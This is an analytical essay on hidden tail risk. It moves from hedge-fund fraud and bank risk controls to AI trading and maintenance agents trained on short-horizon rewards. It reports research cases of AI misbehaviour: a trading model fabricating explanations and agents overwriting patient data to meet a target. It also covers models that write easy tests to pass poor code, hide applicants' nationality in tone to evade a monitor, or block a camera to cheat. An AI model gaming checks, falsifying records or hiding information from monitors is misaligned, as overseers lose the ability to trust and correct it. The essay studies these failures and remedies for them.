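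They also falsified the positions and returns. Tournant sent one prospective investor a list of 576 positions in which he had changed 31 from sold to bought, so that sources of risk looked like protection. That investor put money into the fund. For another investor, he changed the loss on one day in August 2015 from 18.26% to 9.26%.

Several people had a chance to discover the fraud. Colleagues saw the managers changing numbers but accepted their explanation that they were correcting errors, partly because the back office did make errors. In 2017 internal auditors found outdated risk figures in the marketing materials. They left the follow-up review to the funds' own product specialists, whose pay depended on the funds' performance. Nobody in risk or compliance was responsible for checking that the funds held the promised puts. The funds meanwhile brought in about a quarter of the firm's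 revenue.

In the market crash of early 2020, the funds lost more than $7 billion, including over $3.2 billion of the money investors had put in. The Allianz unit agreed to pay more than $1 billion to settle the SEC's charges and, with its parent company, over $5 billion to the victims. Tournant pleaded guilty to investment adviser fraud in June 2024, according to the hedge-fund news service Opalesque (2025). He had earned more than $60 million from the firm. The courts made him give up $17.6 million and sentenced him to 18 months of home confinement, the SEC (2025) reports.

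The stress tests worked in this case. If investors had received the reports directly from the company that produced them, they would have seen the 42% figure years before the crash. Sending the reports through the managers removed most of the benefit of having an independent company write them.

### Do stronger risk managers make banks safer?

Famous failures can give a misleading picture of inspection because the losses that risk managers prevent seldom make the news. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Ellul and Yerramilli (2010) looked for the effect of inspection across the 74 largest listed US bank holding companies, the parent companies of banks.

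The researchers scored each company's risk management from its public filings. A company scored higher if it had a chief risk officer, and higher still if that officer was among its five best-paid executives or earned a salary close to the chief executive's. The score also reflected how often the board's risk committee met and whether its members had banking experience. To measure tail risk, the researchers averaged the company's share returns on the worst 5% of days for the stock market.

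Between 2000 and 2008, an increase of one standard deviation in the score was associated with a drop of 0.62 standard deviations in tail risk the following year. Companies with high scores in 2006 also held fewer mortgage securities without government-sponsored backing during the crisis, and fewer of their loans went bad. The published version of *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* covers 1995 to 2010 and finds lower tail risk and higher returns on assets at companies with stronger risk management.

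The main difficulty is that cautious banks may both hire powerful risk managers and avoid dangerous investments, so the risk managers may deserve little of the credit. The bias could also run the other way, because a bank that knows it is taking a lot of risk may strengthen its controls. Ellul and Yerramilli partly addressed this by comparing each company with itself over time, which removes the effect of cultural differences that stay the same. But a new chief executive might make a bank more cautious and promote its risk officer in the same year, so the researchers also used data from at least three years earlier to isolate the effect of risk management. The result held, which makes a real effect more likely, assuming those older conditions don't influence current risk in some other way.

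The finding about mortgage securities is more persuasive than the one about tail risk because it is based on the banks' holdings rather than their share prices. Ellul and Yerramilli also cite a study by Keys and colleagues, who found fewer defaults on mortgages from lenders whose risk managers were relatively well paid.

Setting up a risk committee seems to do much less. JPMorgan's investment office had one in 2012, the year of its large trading losses. In *Why do bank boards have risk committees?*, Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues (2021) found that creating a board risk committee did not reduce a bank's risk on average. They argue that such a committee can be valuable without making the bank less risky. The two studies are compatible if risk depends on the risk manager's power and status, which Ellul and Yerramilli measured and which a bank doesn't automatically provide by forming a committee.

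### Secrecy, skill and untested scenarios

Hedge-fund managers have a legitimate reason to resist inspection, because a rival who learned their positions could copy their strategy. As a compromise, an independent firm could see the positions and tell investors only how much the fund would lose in agreed scenarios. For a fund like Lo's second one, the manager would also have to disclose the trading rule, which is usually the most valuable secret.

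The inspector has to understand the strategy too. Lo's lists of what matters for a share fund and for a bond fund hardly overlap. The inspector of a share fund needs to know, for example, how easily the fund can borrow shares to bet against them, while a bond fund's results may depend on how early homeowners repay their mortgages. A pension fund that invests in ten strategies may need several kinds of expert, and it has to pay them even if they find nothing.

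Even a skilled inspector can test only the scenarios that somebody thinks of. The usual choice is to replay past crises, as LJM did, but this misses anything new. Before 2007, AAA mortgage securities had no history of heavy losses to replay. Bank supervisors from five countries found that the banks with heavy losses in the crisis that followed had relied too much on credit ratings and past data, according to a report cited by Ellul and Yerramilli.

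An inspector can instead choose a ruinous loss and work backward to what could cause it. At UBS, this would have meant asking how the super senior CDOs could lose $20 billion, which might have led someone to consult the bank's own subprime analysts. The exercise can't show how likely a scenario is, and managers may dismiss it as far-fetched.

Traders can also prepare for a test if they know the scenario in advance, as Tournant allegedly did with his cheap puts. Inspectors can make this harder by testing falls of many sizes and changing the scenarios without notice. Changing the scenarios makes results harder to compare from month to month, unless inspectors keep a few fixed.

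## Do AI agents that trade show the same pattern?

The operator of an AI trading agent can record every order it places and every text it reads, so its positions should be easier to inspect than a hedge fund's. But people mostly compare these agents by their profits over short periods, and judging human managers this way rewards hidden tail risk. Researchers know a fair amount about the visible risks agents take and how badly short tests rank agents, but much less about whether an agent will choose a hidden risk because doing so improves its score.

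### How researchers test trading agents

Most recent trading agents rely on a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots. At each decision, software sends the model a text with prices, news and current holdings, and the model replies with orders. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 80 studies that tested such orders in past, simulated or live markets. Only 47 reported explicit trading costs.

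*LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) tested six models on replays of three periods in the US stock market: the crash and rebound of 2020, the falling market of 2022, and the rising market from January to November 2026. Each agent started with $100,000. After every fifth trading day, it received a summary of the market, its own portfolio, and recent prices and headlines for 56 large companies. It could hold shares in up to ten of them, and in the main runs it could not borrow or bet on falling prices.

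In a replay, a model may remember what happened next. Live contests avoid this problem but can't be repeated. Wang mentions one called LiveTradeBench, which lasted 50 days. The best-known is Alpha Arena, which gave six models $10,000 each in real money to trade on Hyperliquid, a cryptocurrency exchange. According to *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026), Alpha Arena publishes the models' profits and losses but no data on the software around them. Barton and colleagues studied two large groups of agents that their own laboratory had put into use.

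Simulated tests are often even shorter. *Representation Signatures and Risk-Feedback Alignment in LLM Trading Agents* (Xue, 2026) tested agents in a simulator called TradeArena. *How Execution Assumptions Change Short-Horizon Sharpe Rankings* (Xue, 2026) used the same simulator to test whether the way orders are filled changes which agent ranks first.

| Test | Length | Leverage | Main measures |
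| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wang's replay | 217 to 253 trading days | None in the main runs, up to 2 times in a side study | Return, Sharpe ratio, largest fall, market exposure, alpha |
| Barton and colleagues, token contest | 21 days | None | Profit or loss |
| Barton and colleagues, futures fleet | 69 days | Yes, typically 5 times | Profit or loss, share of winning trades, forced closures |
| Xue's TradeArena | 120 simulated steps, 52 weekly decisions or 40 hourly ones | A cap on each position | Return, Sharpe ratio, volatility, largest fall |
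| Xue's execution study | 12 decisions | None | Sharpe ratio |

None of these five tests offered options, so no agent could sell a put. But an agent can build a similar exposure from shares and cash by buying more as prices fall, as Lo's second fund did. Wang's results give some idea of whether the agents did this.

### Market exposure without alpha

Wang ran the six models 91 times in total, and no run had a statistically significant alpha. To estimate alpha, Wang subtracted from each agent's return what it would have earned by holding the market, small companies, growth companies and recent winners. These exposures accounted for 78% of the return in the median run. Alpha averaged −2.3% a year, with a plausible range from −4.7% to 0.1%.

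The agents also showed little skill in choosing individual shares. Wang replaced the share in each trade with a random one from the same industry, repeated this 1,000 times, and compared the results. On average, the agents' choices beat 54% of the random ones, compared with the 50% expected from no skill. In 2022 all six models lost less than the market, but only because they kept much of their money in cash.

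The missing alpha is weak evidence against hidden tail risk. An agent collecting premiums for crash risk should have shown some fake alpha in the 2026 period, which contained a sell-off but no crash. But the alpha of a single run has a typical error of about 7 percentage points a year, so a premium of 0.5% a month, or about 6% a year, could easily go undetected.

The agents' behavior in 2020 is more informative. When the market peaked on 19 February, they held an average of 69% of their money in shares. They had cut this to 14% by the time prices hit bottom on 23 March, and at the end of June, with most of the rebound over, they had gone back up to only 42%. Lo's second fund would have kept buying as prices fell. The agents behaved more like someone who buys puts, in that they had some protection against a long fall but gave up gains in the recovery. This was costly, since a simple trend-following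 rule made 67% that year and the best model averaged 25%.

Wang's six models ranged from a small free one to mid-sized commercial ones, and none had special data of its own to trade on. Larger models might trade better or differently.

### Leverage that the users chose

Barton and colleagues' record covers about six months of 2026, with a gap of nearly three months in the middle. In February and March, customers funded 3,505 accounts with real money, and a single language model traded twelve memecoins (cryptocurrencies that usually start as jokes) in each. After 21 days, 16% of the accounts were in profit.

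From June to August, users created more than 500 agents to trade perpetual futures, which are contracts that track an asset's price, never expire, and allow a lot of borrowing. Most agents had $10,000 of pretend money and traded at live prices. The median position had a leverage of 5, so $1,000 controlled $5,000 of the asset, and a move of about 20% in the wrong direction would use up the $1,000. The exchange closes the position before that point, which traders call liquidation. Of 6,400 positions, 205 were liquidated, and these accounted for 74% of the gross losses.

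The agents used leverage of 5 in both the calmest and the most volatile markets, although the share of positions ending in liquidation rose from 0.7% to 4.3%. Leverage did change with the risk tolerance that users set on a scale from 1 to 5, rising by about 0.4 with each step. Agents whose users had told them to chase price trends and trade as often as possible held only 11% of the positions but accounted for nearly two-thirds of the liquidations. Trend-chasing agents set to trade less often had no liquidations in 411 positions.

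In Wang's side study, three models were allowed to hold positions worth up to twice their capital, and none of them borrowed. Total exposure never went above 125%, and it got that high only because prices moved between decisions. In another experiment, an instruction to keep 30% in cash during bad markets cut one model's shareholdings by 30 percentage points. Visible risk therefore seems to depend heavily on what the operator asks for and allows, and both studies show little sign of models seeking leverage on their own.

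If 3% of positions cause three-quarters of the losses, that may sound like tail risk, and in a sense it is. But the rest of the record looks nothing like a put seller's long run of wins. The fleet made money on only 41% of its trades in one four-day sample, against 50% for ordinary human traders on the same exchange. By late July it had lost $217,000 after fees. Anyone judging these agents could see both the leverage and the poor results. (The pretend accounts also liquidated positions later than the real exchange would have, so the true risk was higher than these figures suggest.)

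Spelling out a danger did not make agents more careful. In 45% of cases, the agent stated how far the price could move before liquidation and then took a position of the usual size. Of those positions, 5.8% ended in liquidation, compared with 1.2% of the others. Barton and colleagues think agents tended to state this distance when they were trading aggressively anyway. They estimate that automatically closing each position after a 2% loss or a 4% gain would have improved the average result by 0.39 percentage points, mostly by preventing very large losses.

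### How short tests scramble the ranking

A language model's answers vary from run to run, and this variation alone can change which model wins. In Wang's replay, two runs of the same model that differed only in their random seed finished 5.2 percentage points apart on average. The best and worst of the six models in 2026 were only 8.7 points apart.

The futures fleet shows the same problem outside a replay. An agent's rank in one period had almost no relation to its rank in the next, with a correlation of 0.018. In one case, shifting an otherwise identical agent's schedule by 15 minutes turned a loss of $88 into a gain of $21.

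Xue's execution study isolates another source of instability, the way orders are filled. It compared twelve strategies, five guided by language models and seven by simple rules, on the same simulated prices for two assets. In one version, orders were filled immediately and in full at about the closing price. In a more realistic version, they were filled one step later, at a somewhat worse price and sometimes only in part. Xue ranked the strategies by Sharpe ratio in each version, then compared the two rankings using a rank correlation that is 1 when the order stays the same and 0 when the rankings are unrelated.

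The correlation was 0.82 in calm markets (plausible range 0.48 to 0.94) and 0.21 in volatile ones (0.00 to 0.52), where about 40% of all pairs of strategies swapped places. The model DeepSeek V4 Pro, for example, went from ninth to second. Because the two ranges overlap, the gap between calm and volatile markets isn't certain. In a test with ten assets instead of two and slightly fewer strategies, the volatile-market correlation rose to 0.85.

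The ranking by total return was steadier than the ranking by Sharpe ratio (0.70 in volatile markets). Each Sharpe ratio used a standard deviation calculated from only twelve returns, so a delay that moves one large return in or out of the portfolio can change that standard deviation a lot while hardly affecting the final balance.

Random seeds and order delays can help or hurt any agent, so their effects are not evidence that short tests favour dangerous agents. A researcher can average these effects out by running more tests. Hidden tail risk, however, raises the score in nearly every test without a crash, so using more seeds on the same quiet months would not expose it.

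### Training agents on trading rewards

The agents described so far followed written instructions. A developer can also train an agent by reinforcement learning on its trading results, and what the agent learns then depends on how the reward is calculated. A natural choice is the Sharpe ratio, because it accounts for risk.

Hêche, Barakat and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Policies for Natural Gas Futures Trading Using Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, tried a version of this on European gas futures, with daily data from 2017 to 2022 and episodes of five trading days. The agent could bet on a rise or a fall with up to ten contracts. Its daily reward was

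contracts held × price change ÷ standard deviation of the last ten price changes.

The researchers measured caution by counting how often an agent held seven or more contracts in a volatile market, relative to the boldest possible agent. An ordinary forecasting model that ignored volatility scored 40%. Six of the seven kinds of agent trained on the Sharpe-based reward scored higher, up to 61%. The reward did improve the agents' profits.

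The lack of caution follows from the reward formula. Doubling the position doubles the reward, so an agent that expects a rise should hold as many contracts as it can, however volatile the market. Unlike this reward, a true Sharpe ratio stays the same when the position doubles, and it falls when the agent's own returns become more erratic.

It also caps the penalty for a crash. Today's price change is one of the ten used to calculate the standard deviation, so a larger loss also increases the divisor. After nine quiet days, the penalty for a crash is about 3 points per contract, whether the price falls by a quarter or by three-quarters.

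Suppose this formula were used to score the monthly returns of the noisy version of the invented strategy described earlier. A good month would add about half a point on average. A crash would subtract about 3 points and push the scores of the next nine months close to zero. With crashes in 1% of months, the strategy would still average nearly half a point a month, although its expected gain over cash is zero. An agent trained this way could learn to favor the strategy even if its training data contained many crashes. This is only arithmetic, since Hêche and colleagues didn't offer their agents such a strategy, but it shows that a risk-adjusted reward can hide a tail risk that a simple total of profits and losses would reveal.

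Rewarding agents for keeping expected shortfall low worked better, and two of three algorithms took less risk. At the strictest setting, one algorithm's score for risky positions fell from 43% to 14% and the other's from 61% to 21%, but both lost more than two-thirds of their profit. The third algorithm took slightly more risk, for no obvious reason.

*Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning Reward for Financial Trading* (Srivastava, Aryan and Singh, 2025) suggests mixing four measures, arguing that a single one invites reward hacking. One of the four penalizes losing periods. For the original invented strategy, this penalty is zero until the first crash, so the mixture also misses the tail risk before then.

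There is direct evidence of reward hacking by a trained trading model, though of a different kind. In *Trade-R1*, Sun, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to pick Chinese shares from the daily news. Its reward was the return on its picks over the next ten days, minus the return on the index. In a four-month test on Chinese shares, it made 37.6%, against 32.6% before training. But the rate of made-up statements in its explanations, as judged by another model, rose from 2% to 23%. On US shares, which it hadn't been trained on, it made 12.6%, against 16.9% before training. Sun and colleagues conclude that it had learned to pick shares that had recently risen and make up reasons for choosing them.

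They then made the reward also depend on the quality of the explanation. Multiplying the return by a quality score created a problem, because a bad explanation then reduced the penalty for a losing trade. Explanation quality averaged 0.71 on winning trades and 0.58 on losing ones. A revised formula, which increases the penalty when a losing trade has a poor explanation, cut the rate of made-up statements to 0.1%.

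The repaired model gave far better explanations than the original, but it was no safer. Its largest fall during the Chinese test was 12.0%, against 9.8% for the untrained model, and on US shares it still earned slightly less than the untrained model. Both markets rose over those four months, so the test can't show whether either version had taken on a risk that would appear only in a crash.

### When many agents hold the same thing

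A risk that each agent takes openly can still surprise a financial supervisor if thousands of agents take it together. In the memecoin contest, every account used the same model. On 1 March, 1,544 of the 3,454 active accounts bought the same token within one hour. Portfolios also became more alike as the contest went on.

A single agent can make a similar mistake within its own portfolio. In Xue's TradeArena, language models that managed 51 US shares justified each holding separately and overlooked that some of the shares tended to move together. The simulator's risk controls then reduced these positions.

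*Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets* (Aldridge, 2026) uses a mathematical model to show why supervisors could miss such herding. In the model, each period's return is the sum of random news and a push from traders. Herders push in the direction of the last move, and arbitrageurs push against it. If the push is as large as a typical piece of news, a fall is followed by another fall 84% of the time with herders, so a run of falls lasts 6.3 periods on average. With arbitrageurs, a fall is followed by another 16% of the time, and the average run lasts 1.2 periods.

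The two markets have the same volatility, value at risk and expected shortfall, because those measures are calculated one period at a time. To tell the markets apart, a supervisor would have to check whether falls tend to follow falls. Real markets are more complicated, but the same point applies to them, and to human herds too.

### A direct test

None of these studies tests whether agents choose hidden tail risk because it scores well. To do that, researchers would have to offer the same choice under short and long evaluation windows and see whether the agent's decision changes.

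A simple version could use the numbers from earlier. The agent runs a fund and picks one of two strategies, knowing the true odds of each. The safe strategy earns 0.3% a month over cash, and the invented strategy earns 0.5% until it crashes. A rival fund runs the safe strategy. The agent scores 1 if it finishes ahead, 0.5 if it ties and 0 if it finishes behind.

The safe strategy always ties, which scores half a point. The risky strategy wins if it avoids a crash, but the chance of that falls below one half at 69 months. An agent that cares only about its score should therefore take the tail risk in shorter contests and use the safe strategy in longer ones. But the risky strategy earns nothing on average, so an agent that cares about the investors' money should always use the safe one.

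The agent has to keep its choice for the whole contest. Otherwise it could run the risky strategy for one month, get ahead with 99% probability, and copy the rival from then on.

Some agents might pick the risky strategy because they misjudge the odds. To detect this, the researchers could run the same contest but score it by average return, which favours the safe strategy whatever the contest's length. They should also use invented prices and neutral names for the strategies, because language models are trained on a lot of text about the dangers of selling puts and can recall how real markets moved. When one of Wang's models was asked to rank individual shares by their 2022 performance from memory, its ranking had a correlation of 0.69 with the actual one. A later round could use real put options to test whether the agents recognise the same bet.

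The agent should also write a monthly report to its investors, so that the test shows whether it would hide the risk. Taking the tail risk and explaining it clearly is quite different from reporting a steady 0.5% without mentioning that risk.

This experiment would need few resources because it measures the agent's choice, so researchers wouldn't have to wait for a crash. With 100 runs at each contest length, a difference of 20 percentage points between short and long contests would be hard to explain by chance.

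If an agent switched strategies with the length of the contest, that would show that it responds to an incentive it has been told about. Many human traders in 2006 did not understand the incentive they faced, and banks rewarded them anyway. To test whether the same can happen to agents, researchers would have to withhold the odds, train some agents on short windows and others on long ones, and compare the strategies they learn.

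## Could AI agents learn to take delayed risks, and would the financial remedies work on them?

The result of such a training experiment is fairly easy to predict from how reinforcement learning works. In the simplest version, a developer runs many episodes and adjusts the agent so that actions from high-scoring episodes become more likely. A loss that arrives after the last step doesn't affect the score, however large it is, so it can't make the action that caused it less likely. Like the junior managers who ran the invented strategy without understanding it, the agent doesn't have to know about the loss or intend to hide it.

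### A maintenance agent that saves money

Suppose a company has an agent run its computer systems and tells it to cut costs. Each week the agent can check that week's backups and software changes, which costs $1,000. If it skips the check, it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaving a fault that later checks won't catch. The fault will cause a $2 million outage, equally likely in any of the next 52 weeks. Skipping a check therefore saves $1,000 but costs $2,000 on average, so the company should never skip one.

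The table shows what happens if the agent skips every check in an episode.

| Length of episode | Saved | Expected outage losses before the end | Expected outage losses after the end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 13 weeks | $13,000 | $3,000 | $23,000 |
| 26 weeks | $26,000 | $12,500 | $39,500 |
| 52 weeks | $52,000 | $51,000 | $53,000 |
| 104 weeks | $104,000 | $155,000 | $53,000 |

Only the first two money columns count towards the agent's reward. With 13-week episodes, skipping every check looks $10,000 better than doing them all, and even with one-year episodes it looks slightly better. With two-year episodes it looks worse, but the agent can still gain by skipping the last 26 checks, because more than half of the possible outage dates for those checks fall after the episode ends.

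The company could require a log entry for every check, but an agent might write the entry without doing the check. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 language models in 40 simulated workplaces where breaking a rule was the easiest way to hit a target. Some workplaces had deliberately weak controls, such as a script that checked only whether a safety log existed. In one scenario, an agent had to invite 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial and found only 30. It decided that the test results of 25 others were probably data entry errors and overwrote them.

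Nine of the 12 models broke the rules in at least a quarter of their runs. Grok-4.20 had the highest rate, 62.8%, and Claude Opus 4.7 had no violations in 80 runs. The study shows that many models will falsify a record to meet a target, which would make a skipped check much harder to notice. It doesn't show that agents learn to take delayed risks, because nobody had trained the models on these scenarios and the violations took effect immediately.

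### A thousand simulated years and one real one

A developer can run an agent through a thousand simulated years, a test no investor can give a fund manager. The invented strategy from earlier, with its 1% monthly chance of a crash, has an 11.4% chance of crashing in any one year. Over a thousand independent simulated years, it would crash in about 114, and the count would almost always fall between 94 and 134.

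But if the crash is a shared shock, such as a fall in the stock market, a thousand clean records from the same real year contain no more information about it than one. There is an 89% chance that no copy of the agent meets the crash that year and an 11% chance that they all do.

Real deployments are more useful when their failures are independent. If a thousand companies used the maintenance agent and it skipped every check, about 26 of them would have an outage in the first year, assuming their faults were unrelated. If the agent instead left the same fault in software that they all used, they could all have outages in the same week.

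Simulated years have a different weakness, since they include a crash only if the developer puts it into the simulator. If the simulator's monthly crash probability were 0.1% instead of 1%, about 12 of the thousand years would contain a crash. A simulator that replayed a crash-free record would show none.

### Effort that nobody measures

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, prove that when an evaluation measures only some dimensions of a task's quality, an agent puts less effort into the others than its designer would like. They assume that the agent has limited effort to divide among the dimensions, and that it cares partly about its score and partly about what its designer really wants. Their model adapts one from 1991 by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, in which employees neglect the parts of a job that the boss can't measure.

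Suppose the company cares equally about low costs and reliable backups but measures only costs, and the agent gives equal weight to its score and to what the company really wants. Low costs count toward both, while reliable backups count only toward what the company wants, so the agent gives backups half the weight of costs. If the benefit to each goal grows with the square root of the effort put into it, the agent puts 80% of its effort into cutting costs and 20% into backups, whereas the company would want an even split.

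The problem gets worse as an agent gains tools, because every pair of tools can interact in a way that should be checked. With 10 tools, there are 55 things to evaluate (10 tools and 45 pairs). With 40 tools, there are 820. A developer who evaluates five things per tool covers 91% of the total with 10 tools and 24% with 40.

Wang and Huang also argue that a single overall score can't solve this because it measures only one dimension. That seems wrong, since the agent in their model maximises a single weighted total of many dimensions. A company's ten-year profit is also a single number, but it would reflect most of the outages that skipped checks caused.

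The model covers a single period and has no random events, so it can't represent a rare loss that arrives late. It could naturally be extended by treating the systems' reliability next year as an unmeasured dimension, but the proof doesn't cover that extension. The theorem also depends heavily on the assumption that the agent cares about its score for its own sake. An agent that cared only about what the company really wants would divide its effort correctly.

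### An agent that doesn't pay its debts

*Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that stops when its money runs out. Its reward can't fall by more than the money it has left, so someone else bears the rest of any loss. The paper calls this limited liability, the legal term for the rule that a company's shareholders can lose no more than they put in.

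One of their examples is a game in which the agent starts with $1 and picks a coin in each of three rounds. The silver coin always pays $1, while the gold coin wins or loses $10 with equal probability. Silver is better by $1 a round on average, but an agent with only $1 loses just that dollar on a losing gold flip. Its best plan is to start with gold, which gives an expected final balance of $6.88, against $6.50 if it starts with silver. If the agent's owner has to cover its debts, the same plan leaves the owner with $1.25 on average, while three silver flips would leave $4 for certain.

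With ten rounds to play, the agent picks silver first because going broke would make it miss too many later rounds. In general, an agent with little money gambles when few rounds remain and becomes very cautious when many remain. An agent with plenty of money picks the option with the highest average payoff.

A larger penalty doesn't stop the gambling. If the gold coin lost $1,000 instead of $10, an agent with $1 would still lose only $1. The owner can raise the reward for the safe outcome instead, but this is sure to work only if the risky action can't also produce that outcome.

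Jarne Ornia and colleagues also described the game to five language models. Three were reasoning models (OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet), which work through a problem before answering. All three chose gold in the three-round game and silver in the ten-round game. When told to answer quickly, they chose silver in the three-round game too. The two non-reasoning models always chose silver.

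This was a small, informal test of models that are now well out of date, and the prompt told them to maximise expected returns. Still, it suggests that a better reasoner may be more likely to exploit a rule that limits its losses. The formal model assumes that the agent knows the odds exactly and can run out of only one resource, so it describes an agent that gambles deliberately better than one that has never experienced the loss.

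### Why some researchers want shorter horizons

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) argue in *MONA* that training with a shorter horizon can make agents safer, whereas the maintenance example seems to call for longer episodes. They worry about reward hacking that takes several steps, in which an early action sets up a high score later.

In one of their experiments, a language model first wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code that was scored by running those tests. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to write correct but very easy tests, followed by poor code that passed them. In another, the model had to rewrite a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality and then decide on the loan using only the rewritten text. The researchers had set up the data so that nationality perfectly predicted the right answer. The model learned to hide the applicant's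 nationality in the tone of the rewritten text, for example by describing the same finances more critically for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. An automated monitor that penalised any mention of nationality missed this.

An alternative called MONA trains each action only on its immediate reward plus an overseer's judgement of how useful it will be later. An agent trained this way gains nothing from writing easy tests, because the score for the later code doesn't affect the training of the earlier step. In the programming experiment, the MONA agent had a lower measured score than the ordinary agent but wrote better code. In the loan experiment, it stopped using nationality.

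Both arguments can be right because an agent's training has two horizons. The first is how far ahead an action's actual results count toward its reward, which MONA keeps short. The second is how far ahead the overseer, the person or system judging the action, looks, and this must be long for MONA to work. A maintenance agent scored each week on savings alone would have two short horizons, which is the worst design. Under MONA, skipping a check would earn it $1,000 minus the overseer's estimate of the later damage. If the overseer correctly estimates $2,000, the agent learns to do the check, even though its training never includes an outage.

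This protects the company only as well as the overseer understands the risk. An overseer who put the chance of a fault at 1 in 5,000 instead of 1 in 1,000 would estimate the expected damage at $400 and approve skipping the check. UBS's risk managers made much the same mistake with AAA mortgage securities. Skipping a check is a single step, and Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA doesn't prevent single-step reward hacking.

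Good approval is also hard to automate. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) used the third of the original experiments, a small game in which an agent can block a camera and score twice. In the published results, agents given ordinary training cheated in 91.5% of runs, while agents trained using MONA with a perfect overseer never cheated and did the task properly in 99.9%. When Heath replaced the perfect overseer with a trained model, agents in the best version still never cheated, but they did the task properly in only 11.9% of runs. Heath's training runs were far shorter than the original ones, so more training might close much of that gap.

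The obvious way to improve an overseer is to show it what happens after the agent acts, though researchers disagree about whether this is safe. In *RLHS* (2025), evaluators saw simulated future outcomes before rating an AI consultant's advice. This produced more useful advice than immediate ratings did across three kinds of consulting task. But when Farquhar and colleagues based approval on the result of letting a fixed copy of the model finish the task, the loan agent went back to hiding nationality in its summaries.

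Adding later outcomes to the score seems worth the risk for a maintenance agent whose faults engineers understand well. The case for MONA is stronger when an agent can interfere with its own evaluation in ways its overseers wouldn't recognise. Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025, because it can reduce performance and developers could still detect and fix most reward hacking.

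### What reverted code can show

Software companies already use AI agents on a large scale, so they are a good place to look for delayed failures. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a company that set out to double its output of code changes with AI and succeeded after ten months. By then, AI had written about 90% of the changes, and the share of changes that undid an earlier one had fallen slightly. In the 7 or 14 days after an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature.

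This is good evidence against a sudden drop in quality. If the AI had often written code that broke at once, the company would have had to undo more of it. But He and colleagues point out that these short-term measures don't capture defects, outages or code that is hard to maintain. AI's share of the changes rose fastest after November 2025, so much of the AI-written code was less than six months old when the data ended in April 2026.

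Rapid growth in the number of code changes also makes slow faults harder to detect. Suppose a certain kind of fault takes six months to surface, and the number of changes made each month doubles in that time. The faulty changes that engineers undo this month date from when there were half as many changes, so they make up half as large a share of this month's total as they would without the growth. That share could therefore stay flat even if the rate of slow faults had doubled.

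Meanwhile, the share of code changes that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. The share reviewed automatically rose from about 19% to 84%, but nobody yet knows how well automated reviews catch faults that take a year to cause problems.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports the same trend across 224 organisations. By June 2026, human reviewers were writing 36% as many comments per thousand lines on AI-assisted changes as they had on all changes in early 2024. For changes with no sign of AI use, the figure was 46%, so reviewers were commenting less on both kinds of change. Fewer comments mean fewer chances to find faults before they cause an outage, though they don't prove that there are more hidden faults.

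### Translating the remedies

The table lists a possible AI version of each financial remedy. Most are inferences that nobody seems to have tested on an agent that runs operations.

| Financial remedy | Possible AI version | Basis | Who bears a late loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deferral | Calculate the reward later, or retrain after a loss | Inference, though *RLHS* tests simulated outcomes | The firm using the agent, and its customers |
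| Clawback | Make that firm liable, or require insurance | Inference | The firm up to what it owns, then an insurer or the victims |
| Pay based on expected shortfall | Train on the worst outcomes as well as the average | Hêche and colleagues for gas trading, otherwise inference | The firm and its customers |
| Inspection and stress tests | Run a copy of the agent through simulated disasters | Inference | The firm and its customers, if nobody acts on the results |

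### Waiting before scoring the agent

In the maintenance example, the developer could keep counting outages for 52 weeks after the last check and only then calculate the reward. Each skipped check would then save the agent $1,000 but cost it $2,000 on average, even in a 13-week episode. In a simulator, the extra year takes only computing time, which is an advantage over deferring a banker's bonus.

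Outside a simulator, the score arrives a year late, and by then the developer may have replaced the model. The score also reflects a year of other events, so it is hard to tell which of thousands of decisions caused an outage. A longer scoring period gives the agent more reason to falsify its logs, which is the kind of multi-step reward hacking that MONA is meant to prevent.

Deferring a bonus can make a banker careful from the first day, because she knows she may lose it, but an agent that learns only from rewards becomes careful only after a loss has entered its training. That loss has to come from a real outage unless a simulator provides one. Retraining the agent after the outage might teach it to avoid that fault but not its other shortcuts. Telling a language model that someone will review its work in a year might make it more careful at once, since the models in the coin game responded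 to the number of rounds, but that result is weak evidence that it can be trusted with a company's backups.

### Making the firm pay

An AI agent has no money to claw back, so the nearest equivalent is making the firm that uses it pay for the damage. That gives the firm a reason to choose better training and closer supervision, but only if it can afford the loss. Suppose the $2 million outage falls mostly on customers, and the firm has only $500,000. Each skipped check then costs the firm's owners $500 on average and saves them $1,000, so they profit from the agent's bad habit and are in the same position as the agent with $1 in the coin game.

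Compulsory insurance would cover the other $1.5 million. If the insurer could see which checks the agent had skipped, it could charge for each one and remove the profit from skipping. If it couldn't, it would have to charge careful and careless firms the same premium, and skipping checks would still be profitable.

Insurers also rely on their customers' losses being mostly unrelated. If an insurer covers 1,000 firms, each with a 1% chance a year of a $1 million loss, its annual payouts will average about $10 million and seldom exceed twice that. If all the firms use the same model and that model has a flaw, the insurer might face a 1% chance of owing $1 billion. The average payout is the same, but the insurer now has a tail risk of its own.

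### Training on the worst cases

A developer can train an agent to reduce expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst outcomes. This would help the maintenance agent even with short episodes. Only about 0.15% of 13-week episodes without checks contain an outage, but those make up 6% of the worst 2.5% of episodes. The average loss in that group is $120,000 (6% of $2 million) minus the $13,000 saved, or $107,000, so skipping checks would score very badly.

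Developers also have an advantage over investors, because they can let an agent's score fall as far as they like, which investors can't do with a manager's pay. In the coin game, counting the agent's unpaid debts in its score would remove the reason to pick gold.

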